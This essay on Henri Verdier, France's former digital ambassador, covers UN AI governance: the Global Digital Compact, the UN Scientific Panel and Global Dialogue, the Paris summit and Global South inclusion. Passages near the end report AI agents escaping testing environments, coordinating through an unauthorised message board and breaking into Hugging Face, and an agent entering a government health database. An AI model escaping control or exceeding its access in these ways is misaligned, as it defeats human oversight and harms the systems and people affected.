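# Henri Verdier on AI governance at the United Nations and the Global Digital Compact

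## Verdier's post and the UN agreements he dealt with

Henri Verdier, born in 1968, is a French entrepreneur and public official who was France's Ambassador for Digital Affairs from December 2018 to 2025. He represented the French government in international talks on the internet, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and was its envoy for global AI governance at the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. AI governance means the rules, institutions and habits of cooperation through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use AI. During Verdier's term, the United Nations became one of the places where states negotiate AI governance. Their main UN agreement on the subject is the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a text on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for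 the Future.

Verdier came to diplomacy from the digital industry and government IT. He co-founded and ran MFG Labs, a start-up that mined social data, and chaired Cap Digital, a Paris business cluster for digital content and services, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's profile *Henri Verdier*. In 2013 he took over Etalab, the state's open-data office, and a year later he became the government's chief data officer. He then ran the state's central IT directorate. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, contrasts this path with that of his predecessor, David Martinon, a senior civil servant with no digital background. Verdier is now Director General of the Inria Foundation, part of the French research institute for digital science, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*.

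### Whose positions a digital ambassador voices

The role of a digital ambassador varies by country. Denmark sent its first one to Silicon Valley in 2017 to deal with the big technology companies. Other countries appoint a diplomat for cybersecurity alone. The French post has a broad remit that covers security in cyberspace, internet governance, human rights online, and the commercial interests of French technology firms.

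The *Rapport d'activité 2019* of the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, France's foreign ministry, describes the ambassador's job as coordinating the drafting of France's positions on international digital questions and then defending them before other governments, companies and public bodies. The drafting involves the ministries of justice, the armed forces, the economy, culture and the interior, as well as the national cybersecurity agency. Verdier began with a team of three, and by June 2025 the office had seven full-time posts, including his own.

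As ambassador, Verdier normally stated French policy. He helped make that policy, so his speeches from those years are some evidence of his own views, but not conclusive. A few statements are more clearly his own. At a National Assembly hearing in October 2020, quoted by Renaissance Numérique, he described digital sovereignty as the ability to make one's own decisions on privacy, industrial policy and cybersecurity. He called this neither protectionist nor hegemonic, and thought it could help France build coalitions with partners in Africa and Latin America. Since leaving the post, he has also published under his own name.

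Verdier's experience of the UN was mainly in cybersecurity. In 2019 he led the French delegations in two UN groups negotiating over state behaviour in cyberspace, the Open-ended Working Group and the Group of Governmental Experts. Renaissance Numérique describes them as a Russian and an American track, and credits him with promoting an initiative to get past the deadlock between the two. His work on AI that year was largely outside the UN. He followed the negotiations for the Global Partnership on AI, a French-Canadian initiative, and led the ministry's work in a Council of Europe committee on AI. No similar account of his role in the Compact negotiations seems to be public. His office had to deal with the Compact, but it would be a mistake to treat its wording as his opinion.

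### From the policy brief to the Advisory Body

Arguments about the Compact distinguish between multilateral and multistakeholder processes. In a multilateral process, governments decide among themselves, as they do in the UN General Assembly. In a multistakeholder process, governments decide or discuss matters with companies, engineers, researchers and civil society. The UN's Internet Governance Forum is a yearly multistakeholder meeting where participants discuss internet policy but don't make decisions.

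The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, first proposed a digital compact in 2021 and set out the details in a May 2023 policy brief. Under his proposal, member states would initiate and lead the Compact, "with the full participation of other stakeholders". Companies and civil society groups could help implement it if they endorsed its principles and aligned their own policies with them.

AI was one of eight subjects in the brief. Guterres argued that companies were racing to market with systems whose outputs nobody could yet explain or rely on, and that industry self-regulation was not enough. He counted over 100 sets of ethical AI principles and thought they needed to be made compatible across borders. His proposals included a joint research effort on safe AI between states and industry, possible bans on uses of technology that human rights law cannot justify, and a high-level advisory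 body on AI. He also wanted a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to review progress on the Compact as a whole, with no negotiating role.

In the brief, member states were to establish the advisory body, but Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) himself in October 2023, for twelve months, after an open call for experts. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, while the Advisory Body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, report at least 1,800, from 128 countries. The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from government, business, universities and civil society. They served in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their employers to anything.

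The members produced an interim report in December 2023 and a final one on 19 September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). In between they held 18 expert sessions with more than 500 participants and took in over 250 written submissions. The final report represents what they called a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. Their diagnosis was that existing AI initiatives left out too many countries (118 were party to none of the seven they sampled), coordinated badly with each other and seldom led to action. They made seven recommendations:

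1. An international scientific panel of independent experts. It would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A policy dialogue between governments and other stakeholders, twice a year, on the margins of existing UN meetings. States could use it to compare rules and, if they wished, to report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.
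3. An AI standards exchange, where standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a common register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems. Terms such as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definition.
4. A capacity development network linking UN-affiliated centres, which would offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
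5. A global fund for AI, with money and in-kind gifts from public and private sources, for countries that could not otherwise get computing power, models or data.
6. A global AI data framework, with shared principles on training data, standards for recording where the data came from, and arrangements such as data trusts for exchanging it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six and coordinate the UN's many agencies.

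The list does not include a regulator. Their terms of reference included considering a new international AI agency, but the members decided against recommending one for the time being. They cited the practical difficulty of building large institutions. They also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear technology depends on specific materials that states largely control, whereas AI's strongest capabilities are spread across industry and states. They did name developments that might justify an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain.

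### What states agreed in the Compact

Governments negotiated the Compact on a separate track, and Sweden and Zambia led the talks in the final year. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the process, including the first full draft of 1 April 2024. Heads of state and government adopted the final text by consensus on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York. States had clashed over cross-border data flows and military uses of technology, and not all of them liked the result, according to Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation.

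The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, so states do not sign or ratify it, and the Assembly generally cannot bind its members' conduct by resolution. States promised to carry it out only while "respecting national policies and priorities and applicable legal frameworks". A government that ignores it will face difficult questions at review meetings but no penalty. Companies and other organisations may endorse it voluntarily.

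The Assembly can set up UN bodies on its own authority, and the Compact's AI commitments are firmest in this area. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page by the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, reproduces the wording. States "commit to" establishing a multidisciplinary scientific panel on AI within the UN, with balanced geographic representation, and to initiating a global dialogue on AI governance that involves governments and all relevant stakeholders. These commitments match the Advisory Body's first two recommendations, though the Compact sets no timetable for the dialogue's meetings.

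States asked only for proposals on money and staff. The Advisory Body wanted a global fund, but states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking the fund idea into account. He delivered them in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). A year later he was still calling for a fund, according to the United Nations' *News and Resources* page for 2026.

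The Advisory Body's proposal for a dedicated AI office had more success. In the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General to propose a digital office that would absorb the office of his technology envoy. That office now exists as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It supports the UN's AI work, but its remit covers digital technology generally.

States greatly weakened the remaining three recommendations. They called on standards organisations to collaborate instead of creating a standards exchange. They also encouraged partnerships and promised to use existing UN mechanisms instead of creating a capacity network. They dropped the global AI data framework as a distinct project, though they promised to promote cooperation on representative data sets and dealt with data governance elsewhere in the Compact.

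The Compact roughly matches two of the recommendations in the Advisory Body's final report, contains weaker versions of four and omits one. This comparison overstates the report's influence, because the report came out only three days before the summit, and the April 2024 draft of the Compact already contained a scientific panel and an annual AI dialogue. The Advisory Body's interim report and consultations may have helped to put them there. The April draft was also stronger in places than the text states adopted. It recommended that the Assembly establish a digital office and asked the Secretary-General to propose its structure, funding and staffing, whereas the final text only asks him for a proposal to establish one. The draft also provided for a high-level review of the Compact every two years, but the final text schedules only one, during the Assembly session that opens in September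 2027.

### The August 2025 resolution

The Compact left the design of both AI bodies to further negotiation, which took until the following summer. By then France was preparing to replace Verdier as ambassador. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, according to its record. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) would be established and run. States excluded military AI from the remit of both.

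The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose financial and other conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country.

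Its task is to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The members may therefore tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger, but not which law to pass. They may set up working groups, consult outside experts and write thematic briefs, and their co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. They have no power to inspect AI systems or demand information from companies.

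The Scientific Panel can still be direct within those limits. UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* presents the panel's first thematic brief, which deals with an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The UN office describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a way people could lose control of AI. The Advisory Body had named a similar danger as a possible reason for creating an agency. The panel can document this danger, but states decide whether to act on it.

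The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting, not a standing organisation. The Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and stakeholders meet in a common plenary, with a high-level segment for governments, and the Scientific Panel presents its report. The agenda covers safe AI systems, gaps in capacity, social and cultural effects, compatibility between national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. It does not include the voluntary reporting of AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had wanted.

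Each Global Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Participants do not adopt rules. The process comes closest to negotiation after the second meeting, when the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Unlike the multistakeholder discussion that precedes them, these consultations are intergovernmental, though other stakeholders may contribute.

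UN ODET counted more than 3,000 participants and 163 represented countries at the first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. States gave neither body its own budget. The Secretary-General must support them from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. At the 2027–28 review of the Compact, the General Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue.

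## One AI body or a coordinated system of many

When the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue began, the G7 group of large advanced economies, the OECD, the Council of Europe and a series of AI summits were already working on parts of AI governance, each with its own members, agenda and rules. Diplomats call this fragmentation. Governments that dislike it can push for one strong institution or try to make the existing ones work together. Verdier leaned towards the second approach, though his statements from 2024 and 2025 contain no full design for it.

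### Why Verdier wanted international rules

In *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?*, an interview for Polytechnique Insights, Verdier (2024) said that governments had tacitly agreed ten years earlier not to regulate social networks, and that the companies had since grown so large that changing their course was very difficult. He said most developed countries didn't want to repeat the mistake with AI. He argued that regulation needed an international basis because a digital company can set up in one country and operate in another.

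Verdier did not think everything should move to the global level. Europe had learned that national rules could not control the largest companies, but that those companies negotiated when they faced a European framework. He also thought that a bloc creates tensions when it applies its rules beyond its borders, and he did not want to encourage an international order built on such decisions.

Verdier favoured collective rules mainly because states fear falling behind if they act alone. European states have the legal right to ban the development of certain AI systems, he said, but they worry that other powers would carry on and leave them weak and obsolete. Nobody wants "unilateral disarmament", so everyone would prefer to decide together. By this logic, an agreement is worth little if the strongest AI powers stay out of it.

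Verdier wanted states to agree on principles before looking for treaties. In May 2024 he saw an early consensus on four points: no uses contrary to human rights, technology that serves its users' interests, proof of precautions against bias, and enough transparency for experts to audit the models. He doubted that AI needed an entirely new legal framework, since the EU's data protection law, the existing responsibilities of publishers and two or three other texts might be enough. In an undated interview from his years as ambassador, The Journal's *World needs global regulation to manage Artificial Intelligence spread, French expert says*, he asked for "smart and small" rules. He cited the Suez Canal agreement, which he said was seven pages long, as a model, and the Channel Tunnel treaty, which he put at 7,000 pages, as an example to avoid. He also thought a global framework was achievable.

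### The Paris working group

The AI Action Summit of February 2025 gave France a chance to try this approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* attributes one line on governance to Verdier, a call for "a collective and inclusive governance architecture". In the surrounding text, the organisers described a piecemeal system in which the G7's Hiroshima process, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a 2024 company accord on deceptive election content had all started without coordination. The resulting frameworks sometimes competed, and differences between regional rules hurt smaller companies, which are less able to deal with several legal systems. AI developers faced strict demands for commitments, but few competent institutions could enforce those commitments.

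The AI Action Summit's organisers concluded in the press kit that "one single governance initiative is not the answer". They wanted to coordinate existing initiatives, such as the Global Partnership on AI, and to help carry out the Compact.

Verdier's own contribution was a working group on global AI governance. Canada had agreed to co-chair it, according to a September 2024 declaration by Canada and France, but the group's final statement carries the names of Verdier and Abhishek Singh, of India's IT ministry. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 52 participants: 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. The press kit mentions 70 partners. Neither document explains the difference, but the larger figure may include people the organisers consulted outside the group. Copies of both documents are on third-party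 websites, but no French government original of either seems to be online.

The group met for seven months. Its method was to map what needed governing before anyone designed institutions to do it. From the outset, the members took "governance" to include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good practice and open standards as well as regulation. Their map began with five principles:

- inclusive growth and well-being
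- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

These are the OECD's AI principles almost word for word, so the members were building on an existing agreement. They added newer concerns, including linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources. They also thought public infrastructure, open standards and skills mattered as much to good governance as texts and commitments.

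The group made less progress on how institutions should fit together. It reached no conclusion on how to make standards and policies compatible, or how to reconcile international law with national or regional preferences. Co-chairs Singh and Verdier then wrote that the range of issues called for the design of an AI governance "system", but they admitted that the group had not properly debated this. This was their own view, so it is not evidence that 29 states preferred a coordinated system to a single body.

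The members also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on the organisations' own reports. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check these reports. They left it with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials responsible for carrying out the Compact. This was scrupulous, but it means outsiders can't see which overlaps and gaps the group found. It also exposed a weakness in the approach, because nobody can coordinate the various bodies until somebody is able to check what they are doing. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L’intelligence artificielle* (2025) nevertheless lists the mapping exercise among the summit's results, under the aim of avoiding fragmentation.

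The Advisory Body had also chosen several linked institutions over one agency, but its members were more specific. They gave each proposed institution a task, wanted a small UN office to coordinate them and named developments that might justify an agency later. Singh and Verdier did not name a coordinator or any conditions for creating an agency. Verdier does not seem to have commented publicly on the Advisory Body, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted its proposed office as coordinator.

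### The refusals in Paris

The AI Action Summit's final declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), was close to the French organisers' position. Its signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and promised to align existing efforts and avoid duplication. Nothing public shows which parts, if any, Verdier drafted. China, India and the EU signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives the usual count of 58 countries, but one published list has 58 entries only because Estonia appears twice.

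The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the text, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

Under Verdier's argument about unilateral disarmament, the American refusal did more damage, because European governments that fear restraining themselves alone get little reassurance from a declaration that the leading AI power has rejected. Renaissance Numérique cites the Paris summit as a good example of great powers attending international forums while pursuing their own strategies. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, saw the "major power plays" there as a sign that AI was becoming a source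 of competition instead of a reason for multilateral governance. None of this favours a single body, however, because the US would hardly have accepted a UN agency after rejecting a non-binding statement.

### The case for a stronger UN centre

In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke (2026) makes a good case for a central UN forum. He negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He argues that many of these countries believe international tax and debt rules work against them and have found such rules painful to correct. They want to take part in AI governance before other countries' rules and technology make them dependent. The UN is the only forum where every state can do so.

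Oweke also thinks the UN process can produce results. The national summits produced declarations and pledges with uneven follow-through, whereas the Global Dialogue leads into consultations between governments and then into the review of the Compact. At that review, states could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or begin work on a legal instrument. He expects that without a credible central coordinator, the more than eighty countries now working on AI strategies or laws will diverge further, and the strongest will spread their own rules.

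Oweke's proposal is closer to Verdier's position than the contrast between one body and many suggests. Oweke wants a coordinator with a path to binding commitments, and Verdier also expected treaties eventually. Unlike Verdier, Oweke says where the coordination should happen.

The usual objection to a forum open to everyone is that it can agree only on uncontroversial points. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) treats this as the Global Dialogue's central tension, since universality gives it legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, offered some evidence of both. Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. However, the US took part only at working level. Tanner, Kerry and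 colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that its representative, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth. Participants' priorities also differed. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence they identified. The first is that AI holds promise if its opportunities are weighed against its risks. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution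 can govern AI alone, so the UN should be a place to make existing initiatives more coherent.

Few governments would object to any of this, and none is required to act on it. The last point also closely resembles what the French organisers wrote for Paris. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants considered Geneva the first real opportunity for governments from the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to act like an orchestra conductor, working through existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. That would suit Verdier's approach, but the UN cannot make those institutions follow its lead.

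### Smaller groups and national freedom

Some governments would rather work with fewer partners, and the distribution of computing power is a serious argument for doing so. The Scientific Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between these two would cover most of the hardware behind advanced AI. Including the rest of the UN's members would make the agreement more legitimate but would also delay it.

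China and the United States took a small step in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They hadn't first settled on shared principles, which doesn't fit well with Verdier's sequence. The channel may stop an incident from escalating, but it sets no limits on what either side builds, and other countries will learn only what the two choose to share.

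China and the US are also gathering larger groups of countries around themselves. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials say it will help countries deepen cooperation on innovation. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and said the organization was more about optics than clear commitments. The US leads Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Participants questioned what Pax Silica offers, since it has no public roadmap. The US also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

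The French think tank Ifri (2025) describes a "balkanization" of AI governance among European, Chinese and American approaches. Verdier told The Journal that Europeans should avoid being trapped in a new cold war between China and the US, and should adopt neither the Silicon Valley approach nor the Chinese one. So far, the blocs overlap. Six of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June 2026, including Germany and the EU, had also signed the Paris declaration. El Salvador also joined, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva meeting. Governments are joining whatever seems useful, so a system of many bodies already exists, but without the coordination Verdier wanted.

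The US government says it prefers national freedom of action. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The practical argument for this view is that a national government can act quickly on companies in its own territory and answers to its own voters for its mistakes. For example, no UN body has anything comparable to the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June 2026, under which AI developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release.

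This freedom can also hurt other countries. In the same month, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using the newest and most powerful models of the AI company Anthropic, the US radio station WGAU reported. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". Many Pax Silica signatories then sought reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Their position supports Verdier's view that national decisions about AI need an international anchor, but it gives Washington little reason to accept one.

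### A narrower agreement on severe risks

Another option is to leave culture, copyright and jobs to other forums and negotiate only on the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people build biological weapons. A narrow agreement is easier to negotiate and verify, and rival powers share an interest in avoiding disaster. It could also fit within Verdier's wider system of many bodies, though he had other priorities.

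When asked in 2024 to name the greatest risk, Verdier said monopoly. He feared that the economy, society and the media would come to depend on a few companies that governments could not regulate, and he called this a question of democracy. He did not think an AI that destroys humanity was a real possibility, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now". As a remedy for monopoly, he proposed public funding for open-source models and other digital commons, meaning software, data and standards that anyone may use and that no single company or state controls. People could then innovate without asking permission.

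The remedies for these two fears can conflict. Open models weaken a monopoly, but once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. An agreement on severe risks might require withholding the most dangerous models, which would mean asking permission in at least some cases.

The Paris declaration leaned towards Verdier's ranking. It made avoiding market concentration a priority and praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. In Seoul, leading AI companies had promised to publish plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. Critics accused France of dropping this agenda. The newsletter Transformer's *Leaked* objected that the draft did not meaningfully tackle even present-day harms, and Oweke describes Paris as a shift from safety towards investment and adoption. The Australian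 Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* maintains that the text builds on Bletchley and Seoul. "Dropped" is too strong, but noting a commitment is weak support, and the French foreign ministry wrote that France had tried to widen the agenda beyond risks. It would be unfair to blame Verdier for this, since the summit dealt with trust in AI in a separate strand from governance.

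Severe risks have since moved up the agenda. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which the Scientific Panel examined in its first brief, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the platform, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In September, the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Neither incident came close to destroying humanity, but loss of control is now a practical problem, and Verdier's reassurance in 2024 covered only the models of that time. His worry about concentration has held up better, as the figures on computing power show.

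France's emphasis has changed too. On 23 September 2026, after Verdier had left his post, France's foreign minister chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to agree on common baselines for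 the most advanced systems and common methods of checking their risks. Like Verdier, he would build on existing bodies, but he expects them to produce specific safeguards soon. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to seek American agreement to the framework.

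## What including the Global South would require

At the Paris summit, the French organisers argued for inclusion with a figure from the Advisory Body. Its members had taken seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of the UN's 193 member states belonged to each. Seven states belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The Paris press kit has 119, but the breakdown by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI adds up to 193 only with 118. The seven initiatives were:

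- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

The remaining 68 states were somewhere in between, and 44 of them belonged to only one or two initiatives.

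The only states party to all the initiatives were the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have matched them, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own. The 118 states party to none include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

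Even so, the Advisory Body's method made some countries look more isolated than they were. It left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. It also did not count a country as taking part just because the EU or the African Union had, so an African government that worked on AI only through the African Union would count as absent.

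Membership is also a poor measure of influence, because a government that signs a text counts as much as the one that drafted it. Italy and Canada belong to all seven initiatives and China does not, yet China has far more influence on how AI develops. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies produced 91% of all notable models and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, so a government could join every initiative and still have little say over the systems its citizens use.

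Including the Global South can mean giving its countries a say in how AI is governed, or giving them the means to build and use it. Verdier has dealt with both, but he has said much more about the second.

### A seat at the table

Verdier's main contribution to including the Global South was to share the chair of the Paris working group with India, which gave a large developing country a hand in setting the agenda. In their joint statement, Singh and Verdier called for global action towards "openness, accessibility, and inclusiveness" and wrote that governments should use AI to make the world more equitable. But India was an easy partner to include because, as a G20 member, it was never one of the 118 countries, and the co-chairs didn't explain how less influential countries would get a say. Verdier does not seem to have said publicly how UN bodies should allocate seats or votes.

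Attendance at the UN's AI talks has since improved. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He presumably meant discussions outside the General Assembly, which had already adopted its two AI resolutions.

Small states may want specific rights in their dealings with AI companies, beyond a chance to speak. At the November 2026 summit in Barbados, an interviewer asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the power to cut off access to be a condition of sale. A country could have this power without building any AI of its own,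 but one with a small market will struggle to get a large supplier to agree to it. Seats at the UN would help if many small countries used them to make the demand together.

### Verdier's Indian example

Singh and Verdier claimed that infrastructure, open standards and skills matter as much as texts, and used the slogan "Code is law, infrastructure is politics". The slogan means that whoever designs a digital system decides in practice what its users can do, whatever governments have declared.

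On 10 March 2026, Verdier explained what he meant by good infrastructure in sworn testimony to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependencies. He said he was not speaking for the Inria research institute. The official record is the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026).

Verdier's model was India's digital public infrastructure, a set of shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which anyone may build services. For payments, he said, the Indian state requires every bank to offer free interfaces that other companies' software can connect to. More than 600 private payment services use these interfaces and compete with one another. He said Google still has most of the market but can't shut out its rivals, because it owns neither the data nor the infrastructure.

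He also described a union of rickshaw drivers in Bangalore who did not want to give 40% of their income to Uber. They paid a small local firm about €5,000 to build them their own booking app. It cost so little because the firm could use Beckn, an open standard for describing journeys, identities and transactions.

Verdier did not want the state to run everything. He reported, with approval, three cases in which the Indian designers think it should step in:

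- A monopoly might capture the market.
- So many people benefit from a service, such as digital identity, that public funding is simpler than charging for each use.
- A middleman serves both sides of a market and might cheat either of them, as with drivers and passengers.

Otherwise the state should leave innovation to companies.

He then turned to digital commons such as Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a free world map. They don't give a country control of the whole digital system, he said, but they stop any single actor from seizing it. He also saw them as a basis for cooperation with emerging economies, which are wary of depending on Europe, because open code and standards that they can adapt would signal partnership. He was speaking to French legislators about French and European interests, but he took that wariness seriously. He told the legislators twice that changing the tyrant's nationality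 was not enough. He meant replacing American monopolies with French ones, but an African government could say the same about replacing an American supplier with a European one.

Verdier mentioned the UN only once in the hearing, when he noted that American sanctions had hit some UN officials as well as judges of the International Criminal Court. He did not discuss the Compact, the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue or an AI fund. The inquiry was about France's own vulnerabilities, so this is not evidence of his view of the UN.

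### How far the example carries over to AI

Verdier stressed that India's infrastructure was inexpensive because it consists of interfaces and a logical design, without large data centres. With AI, however, somebody has to pay for the computing power to train a model and run it. His examples show how a country can keep a digital market open, which is only part of what it needs to use AI.

Verdier gave a partial answer when he told the inquiry that Europe was stuck in a race towards gigantic models, and that China, India and many European researchers did not believe this was the future of AI. In November 2026 the Scientific Panel took a similar view of what poorer countries need. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel advised in its second brief that countries can build systems for specific tasks or adapt open models, using rented computing power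 and local data. The panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Public data sets in local languages are probably the closest equivalent in AI to the Indian payment interfaces, because a country can pay for them once and many developers can use them.

Language is also one of the clearest inequalities the Scientific Panel documented. AI developers cater to a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although over 1,000 already have the social, digital and data foundations for inclusion. The gap also affects safety, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local crimes, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* recommends tests developed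 with native speakers, so governments can see how a system performs for their own population.

The panel's most important finding for Verdier's argument is that having access to AI is different from having influence over it. Countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain the use of AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Open models help because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't withdraw access. But users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor misuse, which is a serious problem for a country with few security specialists.

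Access does not guarantee benefit either. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved people's sight because a care network already existed to treat the patients found to have the disease. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and the panel noted that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

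Open standards can't supply clinics, electricity or engineers. Verdier told the inquiry that the Indian model depends on a mature political debate that France does not yet have, and described thousands of people in India discussing these questions day and night. A poor country with a handful of AI specialists would find the model even harder to copy than France would.

Digital commons also need money. Verdier said public funding for them was very small. As ambassador, he had supported a European consortium for digital commons, which took three years of negotiations with Brussels and would get only a few million euros. He warned that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had become completely dependent on its rival Google because Google supplied so much of its money and so many developers. A commons that France offered to Africa without lasting funds could become dependent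 in the same way.

### The dispute over a fund

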